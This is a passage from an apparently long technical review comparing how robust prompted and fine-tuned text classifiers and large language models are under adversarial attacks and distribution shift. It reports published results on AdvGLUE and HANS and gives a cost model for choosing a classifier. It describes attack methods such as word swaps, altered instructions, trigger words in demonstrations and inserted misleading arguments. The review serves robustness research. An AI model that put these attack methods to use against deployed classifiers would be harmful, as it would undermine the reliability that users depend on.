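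The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. Accuracy under attack is the share of texts the classifier still labels correctly after a TextFooler attack.

| Dataset and task | Clean, classic | Clean, prompted | Attacked, classic | Attacked, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 80.6 | 82.0 | 28.2 | 42.9 |
| SST-2, film reviews | 93.6 | 93.9 | 40.2 | 46.9 |
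| AG News, four news topics | 94.5 | 94.3 | 42.9 | 51.5 |
| DBPedia14, fourteen topics | 97.3 | 97.0 | 43.8 | 57.2 |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 87.9 | 88.4 | 41.5 | 44.8 |

Prompting gained about eight points on average across all four attacks on the first three datasets. It also helped BERT-base and GPT-2. Adversarial training adds deliberately disturbed inputs to the training data. On BoolQ under TextFooler, classic fine-tuning with adversarial training scored 39.0%, which was lower than prompting alone, while prompting with adversarial training scored 52.2%.

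Clean accuracy barely reflects these differences. On AG News and DBPedia14, a developer choosing by clean accuracy would pick the classifier that is easier to fool. Raman and colleagues think nobody had tried fine-tuning whole models through prompts on full training sets because doing so barely improves clean accuracy.

Scores under attack probably understate the robustness of both kinds of classifier, because some word swaps change the right answer. Raman and colleagues showed graduate students 83 original BoolQ texts and 167 that TextFooler had successfully altered. The students answered 85% of the originals correctly but only 74% of the altered texts, and their average confidence fell from 90% to 75%. The students suspected tampering in 29% of the altered texts and 6% of the originals.

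Raman and colleagues conclude that prompted classifiers are more robust than the scores suggest. But all the altered texts came from attacks on one classifier, the prompted one with adversarial training. Attacks on the classic classifier may have produced just as many invalid texts, so we can't tell from this check whether the measured gap between the two methods is too large or too small.

### What produces the gain

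Raman and colleagues tested three explanations: that new, randomly initialised layers make classic fine-tuning vulnerable, that prompting helps because it resembles pretraining, and that meaningful label words help. They also varied the number of templates. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler.

| Classifier | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Classic fine-tuning | 28.2 | 42.9 |
| Classic, without the larger new layer | 37.4 | 46.7 |
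| Label words scored at the start-of-text marker, not in a gap | 36.5 | 47.2 |
| Prompted, one template | 35.9 | 48.6 |
| Prompted, four templates | 42.9 | 51.5 |
| Four templates, people's names as label words | 42.1 | 50.3 |
| Four templates, four label words per class | 46.1 | 54.0 |

There is good evidence that the random layers make a classifier less robust. The usual classification head for RoBERTa-base has a layer of nearly 590,000 random weights (768 × 768), followed by a small layer with one row per class. Removing the larger layer raised accuracy under attack by 9.2 points on BoolQ and 3.8 on AG News. Training the small layer first, with the rest of the network fixed, also helped, but less so when the large random layer was still there. Random weights probably cause large, unhelpful changes to the pretrained network early in fine-tuning, which damage what it has learned.

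Meaningful label words made little difference. Replacing "true" and "false" with "jack" and "john" lowered the BoolQ score by less than a point, and Gao and colleagues similarly found that using "cat" and "dog" as label words reduced clean accuracy only slightly.

To test the role of pretraining, Raman and colleagues started from a RoBERTa network with random weights throughout. Prompting then had no advantage. With one template, it scored 11.7% under attack on BoolQ, compared with 14.8% for classic fine-tuning. They take this as evidence that prompting helps because it resembles pretraining. The result also fits the first explanation, that new random layers do harm by damaging pretrained knowledge, because this network had no such knowledge to damage.

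A better test of the pretraining explanation compares a prompted classifier with one that has no prompt but also lacks the large random layer. Raman and colleagues say the prompted classifier does better, but they gave it four templates. With one template, the advantage disappears on BoolQ, where five templates, each used alone, scored between 35.9% and 38.5% and the classifier with no prompt scored 37.4%. One of those templates was just a gap, and another was the meaningless "Ruby emerald" followed by a gap. On AG News, a single template scored about two points higher than no prompt, which is within the variation between training runs.

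About half of the 14.7-point gain on BoolQ comes with the first template, and leaving out a layer gives as large a gain as that template. The other half comes from averaging over more templates, probably because a word swap has to cause errors in several contexts at once. The benefit of averaging is consistent with PET's good results. Using four templates in one model takes less compute than using PET's separate models, and predictions were only about 45% slower than with one template.

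### Why the few-shot study found no gain

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Nookala and colleagues base their main claim on a comparison of few-shot prompting with full training, which differ in both method and amount of data. Raman and colleagues always compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same data. The closest equivalent in the few-shot study is the comparison of LM-BFF with few-shot classic fine-tuning, and it is unclear why prompting did not help there.

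Using relative drop as the measure can't explain why the two methods had almost equal adversarial accuracies. It also would not reverse Raman and colleagues' result, because the relative drop on BoolQ is 65% for classic fine-tuning and 48% for prompting.

The amount of training data is also an unlikely explanation. Raman and colleagues trained classifiers on samples of AG News and BoolQ of different sizes, and the prompted ones were more robust even when the samples were small. The smallest AG News sample had 60 articles, about 15 per class. Among classifiers with equal clean accuracy, the prompted ones also did better under attack. On AG News, prompting needed only 5% of the data to match the robustness of classic fine-tuning on all of it.

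Demonstrations are a more promising explanation. LM-BFF uses them, but PET and the classifiers Raman and colleagues tested don't. PET's adversarial accuracy was about six points higher than that of few-shot classic fine-tuning, a lead of roughly two standard errors that is consistent with Raman and colleagues' results. But PET also trained for fewer steps than LM-BFF, and neither study tested the same prompted classifier with and without demonstrations.

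Some evidence from larger models suggests that demonstrations can mislead. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with solved inference examples in which a sentence pattern always went with the same answer. Some patterns had little effect, but one led GPT-4 to give completely one-sided answers. These models learned only from their input, so the result may not carry over to LM-BFF, which also updates its weights.

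The studies also used different kinds of attack. AdvGLUE's examples are fixed, while Raman and colleagues attacked each classifier directly. A direct attack can find weaknesses that a fixed set misses, but it can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. For example, TextFooler uses the classifier's probabilities to decide which word swaps are helping, so it has difficulty fooling a classifier whose probabilities hardly change, even if other attacks would fool that classifier easily.

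Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed how large this effect can be. They divided a classifier's scores $l_c$ by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

The class with the highest score stays the same, so the classifier's answers don't change. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 and a word swap cuts the lead to 2. With $T=1$, the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.88, so the attacker can see that the swap is useful. With $T=0.1$, both probabilities are within a few billionths of 1, and both round to exactly 1 in single precision.

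On a set of film reviews, making a DeBERTa classifier overconfident in this way raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%. When Raina and colleagues searched for adversarial examples with the temperature corrected and gave them to the overconfident classifier, its accuracy fell back to 17.8%.

Raman and colleagues report no such check. Removing a layer, adding a prompt and averaging over templates could each change a classifier's confidence, so part of the measured gain might be an illusion of this kind, though there is no direct evidence that it is. Repeating the attacks after correcting the temperature of both classifiers would show whether it is. A simpler test would be to score the SST-2 classifiers on AdvGLUE's SST-2 examples, which need no attack search.

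Even a real gain in robustness might not extend to other attacks. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* that prompted classifiers inherit weaknesses from the public pretrained model that classically fine-tuned classifiers do not show.

### Prompted classifiers still learn shortcuts

A classifier can also fail without an attacker if it has learned a shortcut, a surface cue that correlates only spuriously with the right answer. Since few-shot prompting uses so few training examples, one might expect it to leave less opportunity to learn shortcuts.

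The best-studied shortcut in inference is word overlap. In MNLI, when the second sentence reuses the words of the first, the first usually implies it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a test in which the overlap is always high but the first sentence implies the second only half the time. For example, "The managers near the scientist resigned" does not imply "The scientist resigned". A classifier that relies on overlap gets nearly all the pairs with an implication right and nearly all the others wrong, so it scores about 50%.

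Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large through a prompt on 16 MNLI examples per class. Accuracy was 98.7% on the half of HANS where word overlap gives the right answer, and 7.4% on the half where it misleads. After training on SNLI instead, the figures were 91.3% and 31.7%. Shuffling the words of the test sentences into nonsense changed few of the MNLI-trained classifier's answers, so its answers depended little on what the sentences meant.

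Kavumba and colleagues also looked for cues in the second sentence alone, but these results are less convincing. They report that RoBERTa reached 90.1% on matched MNLI when given only the second sentence. RoBERTa-large scores about the same with both sentences, and an earlier study with a simpler model got 53.9% from the second alone, so they probably gave their model both by mistake. If so, their division of MNLI into examples with and without such cues mostly separates easy examples from hard ones. The HANS results don't depend on this division.

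On COPA, where a model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, models trained on up to 32 examples showed no reliance on cues in the answers alone. With 100 examples, accuracy was 84.6% where those cues helped and 80.0% where they didn't. Training on few labels may therefore protect against some shortcuts, but it clearly doesn't protect against word overlap.

Kavumba and colleagues didn't train a few-shot classic classifier for comparison, but Utama, Moosavi and colleagues did in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021). They trained RoBERTa-large on 16 to 512 examples per class and tested it on HANS and two similar tests, PAWS and Scramble. PAWS contains pairs of questions with nearly the same words. Scramble pairs a sentence such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" with a copy in which the nouns are swapped. The table gives F1 for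 QQP and PAWS and accuracy for the rest, and its fine-tuned classifiers were trained on 512 examples per class.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone, no training | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| The same, kept close to the pretrained weights | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
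| Classic fine-tuning | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Prompt-based fine-tuning raised the clean scores by 33 to 47 points and lowered all three shortcut scores. A developer who watched only clean accuracy would have seen steady progress and missed that the classifier had come to rely on word overlap. Prompting did better than classic fine-tuning on each shortcut test, by at most three points.

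Accuracy on the misleading half of HANS fell early in training and then stayed low, changing little with more steps on the same examples. Utama and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to the number of examples rather than the number of steps. This is weak evidence against the idea that LM-BFF did badly on adversarial examples because it trained for longer than PET, although HANS and AdvGLUE test different weaknesses.

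Their remedy is to penalise the classifier for moving its weights $\theta_i$ away from the pretrained values $\theta_i^*$:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ rises during training so that the task loss gradually outweighs the penalty. The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS but only about a third of the loss on PAWS, and it lowered the MNLI score by 1.6 points. This partial recovery supports the view that fine-tuning overwrites useful knowledge from pretraining, which probably also explains why random layers do harm in Raman and colleagues' experiments.

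Training on far more data can reverse the drop in accuracy on HANS. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), RoBERTa-large scored 77.1% on HANS after classic fine-tuning on all of MNLI, well above any few-shot result in the table. A few hundred examples per class may be enough for a model to learn the overlap shortcut but too few to include many counterexamples.

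Model size matters too. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) used prompts to fine-tune OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on 2 to 128 examples in total. They tested the models on the part of HANS where the shared words can appear in any order. The smallest models did badly there however much data they had, as Utama and colleagues' results would suggest. But when models with at least 6.7 billion parameters were trained on just 16 MNLI examples, most runs scored at least as well on HANS as on clean data, and more examples improved both scores. With 16 RTE examples, prompting also did better overall than adding a new classification layer.

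However, those results depend on when training stops. Mosbach and colleagues had picked the point in each run where the model did best on HANS. When they instead picked the point with the best clean accuracy, as a developer normally would, only the largest models did well on HANS. In runs with the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on 50 HANS examples was enough to find a good stopping point and correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the full test. A developer who suspects a particular shortcut could therefore check for it with as few as 50 extra labels, although that would quadruple the number needed for a classifier trained on 16.

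## Large language models that classify from a prompt alone

A developer with little labeled data can use a large language model as a classifier by describing the task in a prompt, perhaps with some solved examples, without changing the model's weights. For these classifiers, clean accuracy predicts fairly well which models will do best on ordinary rewordings, provided the models differ widely in ability. It predicts performance under deliberate attacks much less well. However, the best-known results on attacks date from 2023 and mostly use adversarial examples that researchers made against other models.

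### Instruction, examples and input

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, write the classifier's input as $[P, E, x]$, where $P$ is the instruction, $E$ the solved examples and $x$ the text to classify. For a film review, it might be:

> Is the review positive or negative? A warm and funny film. Positive. Two hours of my life gone. Negative. No reason to watch it.

The model continues the prompt, and a program reads the continuation as a label. Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, the model can give an answer that isn't one of the classes. In the *DecodingTrust* tests, GPT-4 sometimes called a sentence "neutral" when the only options were positive and negative. GPT-3.5 answered outside the options on 2.1% of adversarial inputs, and on 9.8% when the prompt warned that an adversary might have altered the text.

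Errors can start in the text being classified, the instruction or the examples. A change to the instruction can affect every answer because the developer reuses it for all inputs, whereas a change to one text affects only the answer for that text.

*DecodingTrust* found that solved examples resembling the input but with a different correct answer did not mislead GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and generally helped. But when every example containing a meaningless trigger word had the same answer, the word misled both models on inputs containing it, especially if those examples were placed near the input in the prompt. The tests did not measure how much accuracy changes when a developer reorders examples that no one has tampered with.

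### What counts as in-distribution

For a classifier fine-tuned on SST-2, "in-distribution" means "from the same source as SST-2's training data". The term is less precise for large language models because companies rarely disclose what they trained them on. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, could not rule out that ChatGPT had trained on all of GLUE. They therefore used two datasets released in 2022 and suggested calling them "out-of-example", on the grounds that the datasets were not in ChatGPT's training data, although similar reviews and medical texts might have been. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its test sets are out-of-distribution.

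The solved examples in a prompt don't define a distribution either. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave language models examples from Amazon reviews and tested the models on other kinds of text. They then repeated the test with examples from the same source as the test data, which should have helped if the examples worked like training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on tweets rose only from 65.3% to 66.8%, and the accuracy of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, fell from 68.9% to 65.1%.

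For a prompted model, clean accuracy can only mean accuracy on unaltered test items. If the model does worse on another dataset, the new items may be less familiar or harder, or the model may have memorised some of the old ones. Yuan and colleagues point out that researchers can confirm a distribution shift only over time, by using data published after the model's training data were collected.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE

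Wang, Hu and colleagues tested ChatGPT in February 2023 on AdvGLUE's development sets, with an instruction and no solved examples. The few-shot classifiers in Nookala and colleagues' study probably faced the same examples, which allows a rough comparison of adversarial accuracy, in per cent:

| Evaluation | ChatGPT | iPET | PET |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 60.1 | 65.9 | 61.7 |
| QQP | 82.0 | 59.6 | 59.3 |
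| MNLI matched | 67.8 | 60.3 | 55.6 |
| QNLI | 65.5 | 57.4 | 67.9 |
| RTE | 75.3 | 58.1 | 54.0 |
| Average | 70.1 | 60.3 | 59.7 |

ChatGPT is about ten points ahead on average. It trails both few-shot methods on SST-2 and trails PET on QNLI, but those margins are small enough to be due to chance.

Size alone did not help the older models. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 176 billion, had identical error rates on every adversarial task. Both got 59.0% of QQP wrong, the same error rate as a classifier that calls every pair a duplicate, so they may have given the same answer every time.

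*DecodingTrust* reports clean scores, which the ChatGPT comparison lacks. It tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE's larger test set and on the corresponding unaltered GLUE examples, again without solved examples. It compared both models with the best fine-tuned model on AdvGLUE's leaderboard. The last two columns are calculated from the averages, with random guessing as the baseline.

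| Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Relative drop (%) | Above-chance share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 92.7 | 65.8 | 29.0 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 87.6 | 78.2 | 10.8 | 78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1 | 67.4 | 14.9 | 66 |

Choosing by clean accuracy would have been a mistake here, because the fine-tuned model is five points more accurate than GPT-4 on clean data but 12 points less accurate on adversarial examples. Of the two prompted models, the one with higher clean accuracy is also more accurate on adversarial examples.

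The comparison favours the GPT models, however, because Wang and colleagues built AdvGLUE from examples that fooled fine-tuned models of the BERT family. *DecodingTrust* therefore adds a second collection, AdvGLUE++, made by attacking three open language models from 2023. GPT-4's average accuracy was 55.6% on the examples made against Alpaca, 59.0% on those made against Vicuna and 63.3% on those made against StableVicuna. On QQP, it scored 92.2% on AdvGLUE, slightly above its clean score, but 23.1% on the Alpaca examples. Some of the edits may have changed the right answer, but wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

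### Altered instructions

The wording of the instruction can affect accuracy more than the adversarial edits do. With a short instruction, GPT-3.5 scored 85.4% on clean QQP pairs and 82.0% on adversarial ones. A more detailed description of the same task lowered its clean score to 61.1%. *DecodingTrust* concludes that wording has no significant influence on robustness, which is reasonable for the six-task averages but does not account for this 24-point drop.

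Zhu and colleagues systematically altered the instructions while leaving the texts unchanged. They used typos, synonyms, irrelevant additions and phrasing translated from other languages, and searched for the versions that caused the most errors. At least 85% of the people they asked found the altered instructions acceptable. They measured the relative drop in score, averaged over 13 datasets that cover translation and mathematics as well as classification.

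Replacing words did the most damage, with an average drop of about 33%. Typos cost about 20%, and irrelevant additions about 12%. The differences between models were larger:

| Model | Average relative drop (%) |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 69 |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 51 |
| ChatGPT | 18 |
| Flan-T5-large | 13 |
| Flan-UL2 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 8 |

Flan-T5-large has 0.8 billion parameters, yet its drop is far smaller than that of the 13-billion-parameter models. GPT-4's figure isn't comparable with the rest because Zhu and colleagues didn't attack GPT-4 directly, which was too expensive. They reused instructions they had made to attack ChatGPT, and such instructions generally lost most of their effect on other models.

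The drops also exaggerate what an ordinary developer would see, because Zhu and colleagues compared some of their best wordings with some of the worst. They wrote ten prompts of each type, kept the three with the best clean scores, and then searched for the most harmful changes to them.

Adding three solved examples reduced the average drop from about 33% to 21%. The examples also show the model what the task is, so it depends less on the instruction. Demonstrations could still hurt LM-BFF on AdvGLUE, which alters the text to be classified, because examples can't correct those alterations.

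### Fine-tuned and in-context models under natural shift

The contrast between fine-tuned and prompted models looks much the same on natural shifts as on AdvGLUE. Yuan and colleagues built BOSS, a benchmark that pairs one large training dataset with three shifted test sets for each of five tasks. They compared a T5 model fine-tuned on all the training data with larger models that were given only a few examples from it. The table gives accuracy for the sentiment and inference tasks.

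| Test set | Fine-tuned T5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, in context | text-davinci-003, in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (clean) | 90.9 | 87.8 | 84.6 |
| DynaSent | 47.4 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 49.9 | 65.3 | 68.9 |
| SST (film reviews) | 75.2 | 75.1 | 77.2 |
| MNLI (clean) | 89.4 | 68.1 | 71.2 |
| ANLI | 36.2 | 49.5 | 50.9 |
| ContractNLI | 37.1 | 49.6 | 55.3 |
| WANLI | 63.3 | 49.5 | 53.3 |

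The fine-tuned model scores higher on both clean sets but lower on most of the others. Awadalla and colleagues similarly found that in-context models for question answering were more robust than their clean scores would suggest.

The choice of test sets favours the in-context models. Yuan and colleagues wanted a hard benchmark, so they preferred datasets on which a fine-tuned T5 did badly. They left out IMDb film reviews, where a T5 trained on Amazon reviews scored 92.7%, and Yelp reviews, where it scored 89.3%. DynaSent and ANLI also contain examples that people wrote to make earlier models fail, so the shifts they test are not purely natural. A developer whose new data resemble Yelp reviews would have little reason to expect the fine-tuned model to fail.

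Yuan and colleagues found that fine-tuned models with higher clean accuracy usually had higher accuracy on shifted data too. A striking exception was AdvCivil, a set of online comments altered by automated attacks, where models that were better at spotting toxic comments in clean data did worse. They suggest that these models scored better on clean data by relying on surface cues that the attacks removed.

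A simpler explanation is that the two sets contain different shares of toxic comments. T0 without examples classified 10.6% of the clean comments and 80.9% of the adversarial ones correctly, while LLaMA with examples got 89.7% and 20.2%. We would expect about these scores if T0 labelled nearly everything toxic and LLaMA labelled nearly everything harmless. A classifier that labels more comments harmless will gain clean accuracy and lose adversarial accuracy, even if it is no easier to fool.

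### Rewording, model size and reasoning

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of ordinary rewording. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and nobody selected the paraphrases to cause errors. The study tested 34 models, the newest from late 2024.

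Most models did worse on the reworded questions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 28 models lost accuracy, five stayed about the same and one improved. Average accuracy was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on a typical set of paraphrases, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

The rankings hardly changed. Lunardi and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of models:

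$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reverse order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

On every benchmark, tau was above 0.9, so more than 95% of model pairs kept their order. This is good support for using clean scores to choose between a strong model and a weak one. But average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and a five-point fall cannot reorder models that are 30 points apart. The result is less useful for choosing among the top few models, whose averages differ by about a point.

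Rankings may also be less stable when the instruction changes. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 15 models on summarising legal texts with three versions of the prompt. The average tau was 0.683, so about 84% of pairs kept their order, and most of the changes were among mid-ranked models with similar scores. Summarising isn't classification, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a new instruction affects every item, whereas separate paraphrases help on some questions and hurt on others, so their effects partly cancel out.

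Larger models were usually more consistent. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model gave the same answer to every version of a question. Among smaller models, the correlation was −0.51, which Lunardi and colleagues could not fully explain. In their accuracy table, Falcon-7B, two BLOOM models and a small EuroLLM have identical scores on all six benchmarks, close to the 25% expected from guessing. These models probably chose the same option every time, which would make them perfectly consistent despite their low accuracy and may explain the negative correlation.

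*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) found a similar limit with adversarial changes to the prompt. Across 21 pretrained models, those with clean accuracy below 70% had almost no robustness, whatever their size. High clean accuracy was necessary for robustness but did not guarantee it. Size was also an imperfect predictor: one model with 3 billion parameters had a slightly higher robustness score than one with 7 billion (0.60 against 0.57).

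There is very little evidence on reasoning time. Lunardi and colleagues had some models write out five separate lines of reasoning, then chose the answer by vote. Accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, and consistency fell by about 7%. None of these models had the long-reasoning training that is now common, so the result may not apply to current models. There appears to be no published comparison of short and long reasoning on AdvGLUE for a model released in 2026.

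### Attacks on current models

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested models built to classify text from instructions. The best known of these models is Jev, which the company TypeSafe introduced in September. It takes a text, a question and a set of possible answers, and returns probabilities or scores instead of writing a reply.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, altered texts to fool Jev and then gave the same texts to five other models. Two outside language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, checked the edits, and a success counted as "checked" only if both still gave the original answer. The tasks included 50 SST-2 sentences. The published success rates imply the following counts, assuming that every model gave usable answers:

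| Model | Right before attack | Right after checked attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 49 | 13 |
| AutoTrust | 49 | 37 |
| Liquid D1 | 49 | 30 |
| OpenJEV | 48 | 40 |
| KEV | 47 | 31 |
| Bosun | 47 | 32 |

Clean accuracy is between 94% and 98% for all six models. After the attacks, accuracy ranges from 26% for Jev to 80% for OpenJEV. Jev does worst because the attacks targeted it, but the other five still differ by up to 20 points. With only 50 sentences, small gaps could be due to chance. Clean scores this close to the maximum barely help a developer choose between models.

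Robustness also varied by task. Bosun was the easiest of the five to fool on one version of MMLU, where checked attacks succeeded on 62.5% of the questions it had first answered correctly, but they never succeeded on product relevance.

On SST-2, OpenJEV's failure rate fell from 64.6% to 16.7% when Lan and colleagues counted only edits that passed the label checks. Some of the discarded edits had presumably changed the meaning of the text. But the checks also remove any valid edit that GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash mislabels, so they miss errors that all the models share. The true rate is probably between the two figures.

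Lan and colleagues then chose 141 edits that had fooled several models, had people review them, and tested 30 models. All 24 models that had not been used to choose the edits made some errors. GLiNER2.5-Decide, which has only 340 million parameters, had the lowest error rate, at 11.4%. It isn't necessarily the safest choice, because the rate covers only inputs that a model classified correctly before the edit, so a weak model that gets only the easy ones right can look robust.

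In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev with 12 methods and counted how many of its correct decisions changed. Reordering the options, paraphrasing or swapping synonyms changed at most 9.1%, while adding a flawed argument for a wrong answer changed 77.2%. Repeating the same request changed only 0.17%, so random variation explains almost none of this. On a sample of cases, the first attempt succeeded 13.1% of the time, compared with 43.2% for a search guided by Jev's responses.

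This benchmark is a weak measure of Jev's clean accuracy. For 586 of the 862 questions, the reference answer is the one Jev gave consistently. Other language models agreed with nearly all of these answers, but Jev will still get a high clean score because most of the answer key comes from its own answers.

Other recent evidence favours classifiers without task-specific training, within limits. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) tested whether classifiers built on Qwen3 still recognised mathematics problems after GPT-4o disguised them, for instance with programming vocabulary. Classifiers with a small trained network lost accuracy sharply, while methods without training held up better on the easy and medium disguises, but every method scored close to zero on the hardest. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*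 (2026), frontier models rated 49 texts almost the same with and without added strings that fooled a small fine-tuned classifier.

### What a high AdvGLUE score means now

No frontier model released in 2026 appears to have a public AdvGLUE score. The newest entry on AdvGLUE's own leaderboard dates from July 2022 and scored 65.5%. If a current model scored 90%, it might be robust, but the score would have at least two other possible explanations.

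One is poor transfer, meaning that edits chosen to fool BERT-like models in 2021 may miss a newer model's weaknesses. GPT-4's much lower scores on AdvGLUE++ suggest this. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, argue that transferred examples cannot truly measure a language model's robustness. On SST-2, the success rate against GPT-3.5 was 33.0% for existing adversarial examples and 75.2% for examples made against GPT-3.5 itself. Part of this increase may come from trying several edits per sentence and checking meaning with an automatic filter. Still, a score on transferred examples alone probably cannot rule out weaknesses that those examples miss.

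The other explanation is that the training data included the answers. The AdvGLUE team published the test set with its labels in January 2024, so web data collected since then may contain them. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 could not have learned the labels from that release, but it could have been trained on the original GLUE sentences, whose labels were already public and are the same for the adversarial versions. However, GPT-4 got about 12% of the unaltered examples wrong, so it had probably not memorised most of them.

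Three measurements on the same model could separate these explanations:

1. Its accuracy on the published AdvGLUE test set.
2. Its accuracy on new examples, made with the same methods and the same 2021 surrogates from sentences written after the model's training ended.
3. Its accuracy on examples made by attacking the model itself, starting from the same new sentences.

If people check the labels and the new sentences are about as hard as the old ones, a drop from the first score to the second suggests exposure. A drop from the second to the third suggests poor transfer. Lan and colleagues' study comes closest to the last comparison, since the same edits caused Jev to make errors far more often than the other models. However, the study compares different models and uses SST-2 sentences that have been public for years.

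A low score on an old adversarial set is still a warning, because any earlier exposure to the examples or poor transfer of the attacks would have raised the score. Researchers can also use old sets to compare versions of one model. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), for example, uses AdvGLUE++ to test whether compressing language models makes them less robust. A model and its compressed copy learned from the same data, so exposure is less likely to explain a difference between their scores, although compression could also remove some of what the model had memorised.

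## From test scores to reliability in use

A developer who has measured both clean and adversarial accuracy still has to turn them into an estimate of how often the classifier will be right in use. The simplest way is to treat incoming texts as a mixture. Suppose a share $q$ of them are adversarial and the rest resemble the clean test data. With clean accuracy $c$ and adversarial accuracy $a$, expected accuracy is

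$$A(q)=(1-q)\,c+q\,a$$

The table applies this to the average scores from Nookala and colleagues.

| Adversarial share $q$ | LM-BFF | iPET | PET | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.4 | 80.8 | 78.6 | 91.7 |
| 1% | 81.1 | 80.6 | 78.4 | 91.4 |
| 8% | 79.0 | 79.0 | 76.9 | 89.1 |
| 32% | 71.8 | 73.5 | 71.8 | 81.3 |

Setting the expected accuracies of two methods equal gives the break-even share:

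$$q^*=\frac{c_1-c_2}{(c_1-c_2)+(a_2-a_1)}$$

LM-BFF and iPET have equal expected accuracy when the adversarial share of inputs is $0.6/(0.6+6.8)\approx 8\%$. For LM-BFF and PET, that share is $2.8/(2.8+5.9)\approx 32\%$. LM-BFF is the better choice in each comparison when the share is lower. PET is never the best of the three, because iPET scores higher on both clean and adversarial inputs.

The 8% break-even share is fragile because it depends on LM-BFF's clean-accuracy lead of only 0.6 points. If the true lead were 1.6 points, the break-even share would be 19%, and if LM-BFF were slightly behind, iPET would be better at any share. The break-even share also varies by task. It is between 4% and 5% on SST-2, QQP and matched MNLI, but on RTE LM-BFF is ahead on both scores, so iPET never overtakes it.

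*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) similarly compares three image classifiers. One defended classifier was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another scored between the other two on both clean and attacked images, but one of those two did better no matter how often attackers were present.

### What the mixture leaves out

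The formula uses clean accuracy for every input that isn't adversarial, but ordinary inputs may also come from a new source. If that shift lowered LM-BFF's accuracy by one point more than iPET's, LM-BFF would lose its lead even with no attackers. Shifts can easily change which model is ahead, as when school science questions reversed the clean ranking of Boglioni and colleagues' two models.

It also counts all errors equally. Gilmer and colleagues point out that losing an important email to the spam folder costs more than letting a spam message through. Suppose instead that an error on an adversarial input costs $k$ times as much as an error on an ordinary one. The two methods then have the same expected cost when

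$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{c_1-c_2}{k\,(a_2-a_1)}$$

With $k=10$, the break-even share falls from 8% to 0.9% for iPET, and from 32% to 4.5% for PET.

Attackers also respond to results. A spammer who finds a wording that passes the filter will send it thousands of times, whereas a test set counts each example once. If each new attempt succeeded independently and at the same rate as AdvGLUE's examples, an attacker would need about 2.1 attempts on average to get past LM-BFF and 2.4 to get past iPET. After that, the damage depends mostly on how soon the operator notices the repeated message, and the seven-point difference in adversarial accuracy between the two models hardly matters.

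AdvGLUE's scores don't measure how often real attacks succeed, because Wang and colleagues selected its automated examples for fooling their surrogate models. They describe the result as approximately a worst case. A spammer who can't try out messages on BERT and RoBERTa first would probably succeed less often, but one who can test them on the actual filter might succeed more often. The break-even shares therefore help show what the choice depends on, but I wouldn't use them as thresholds.

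### Do adversarial tests resemble real attacks?

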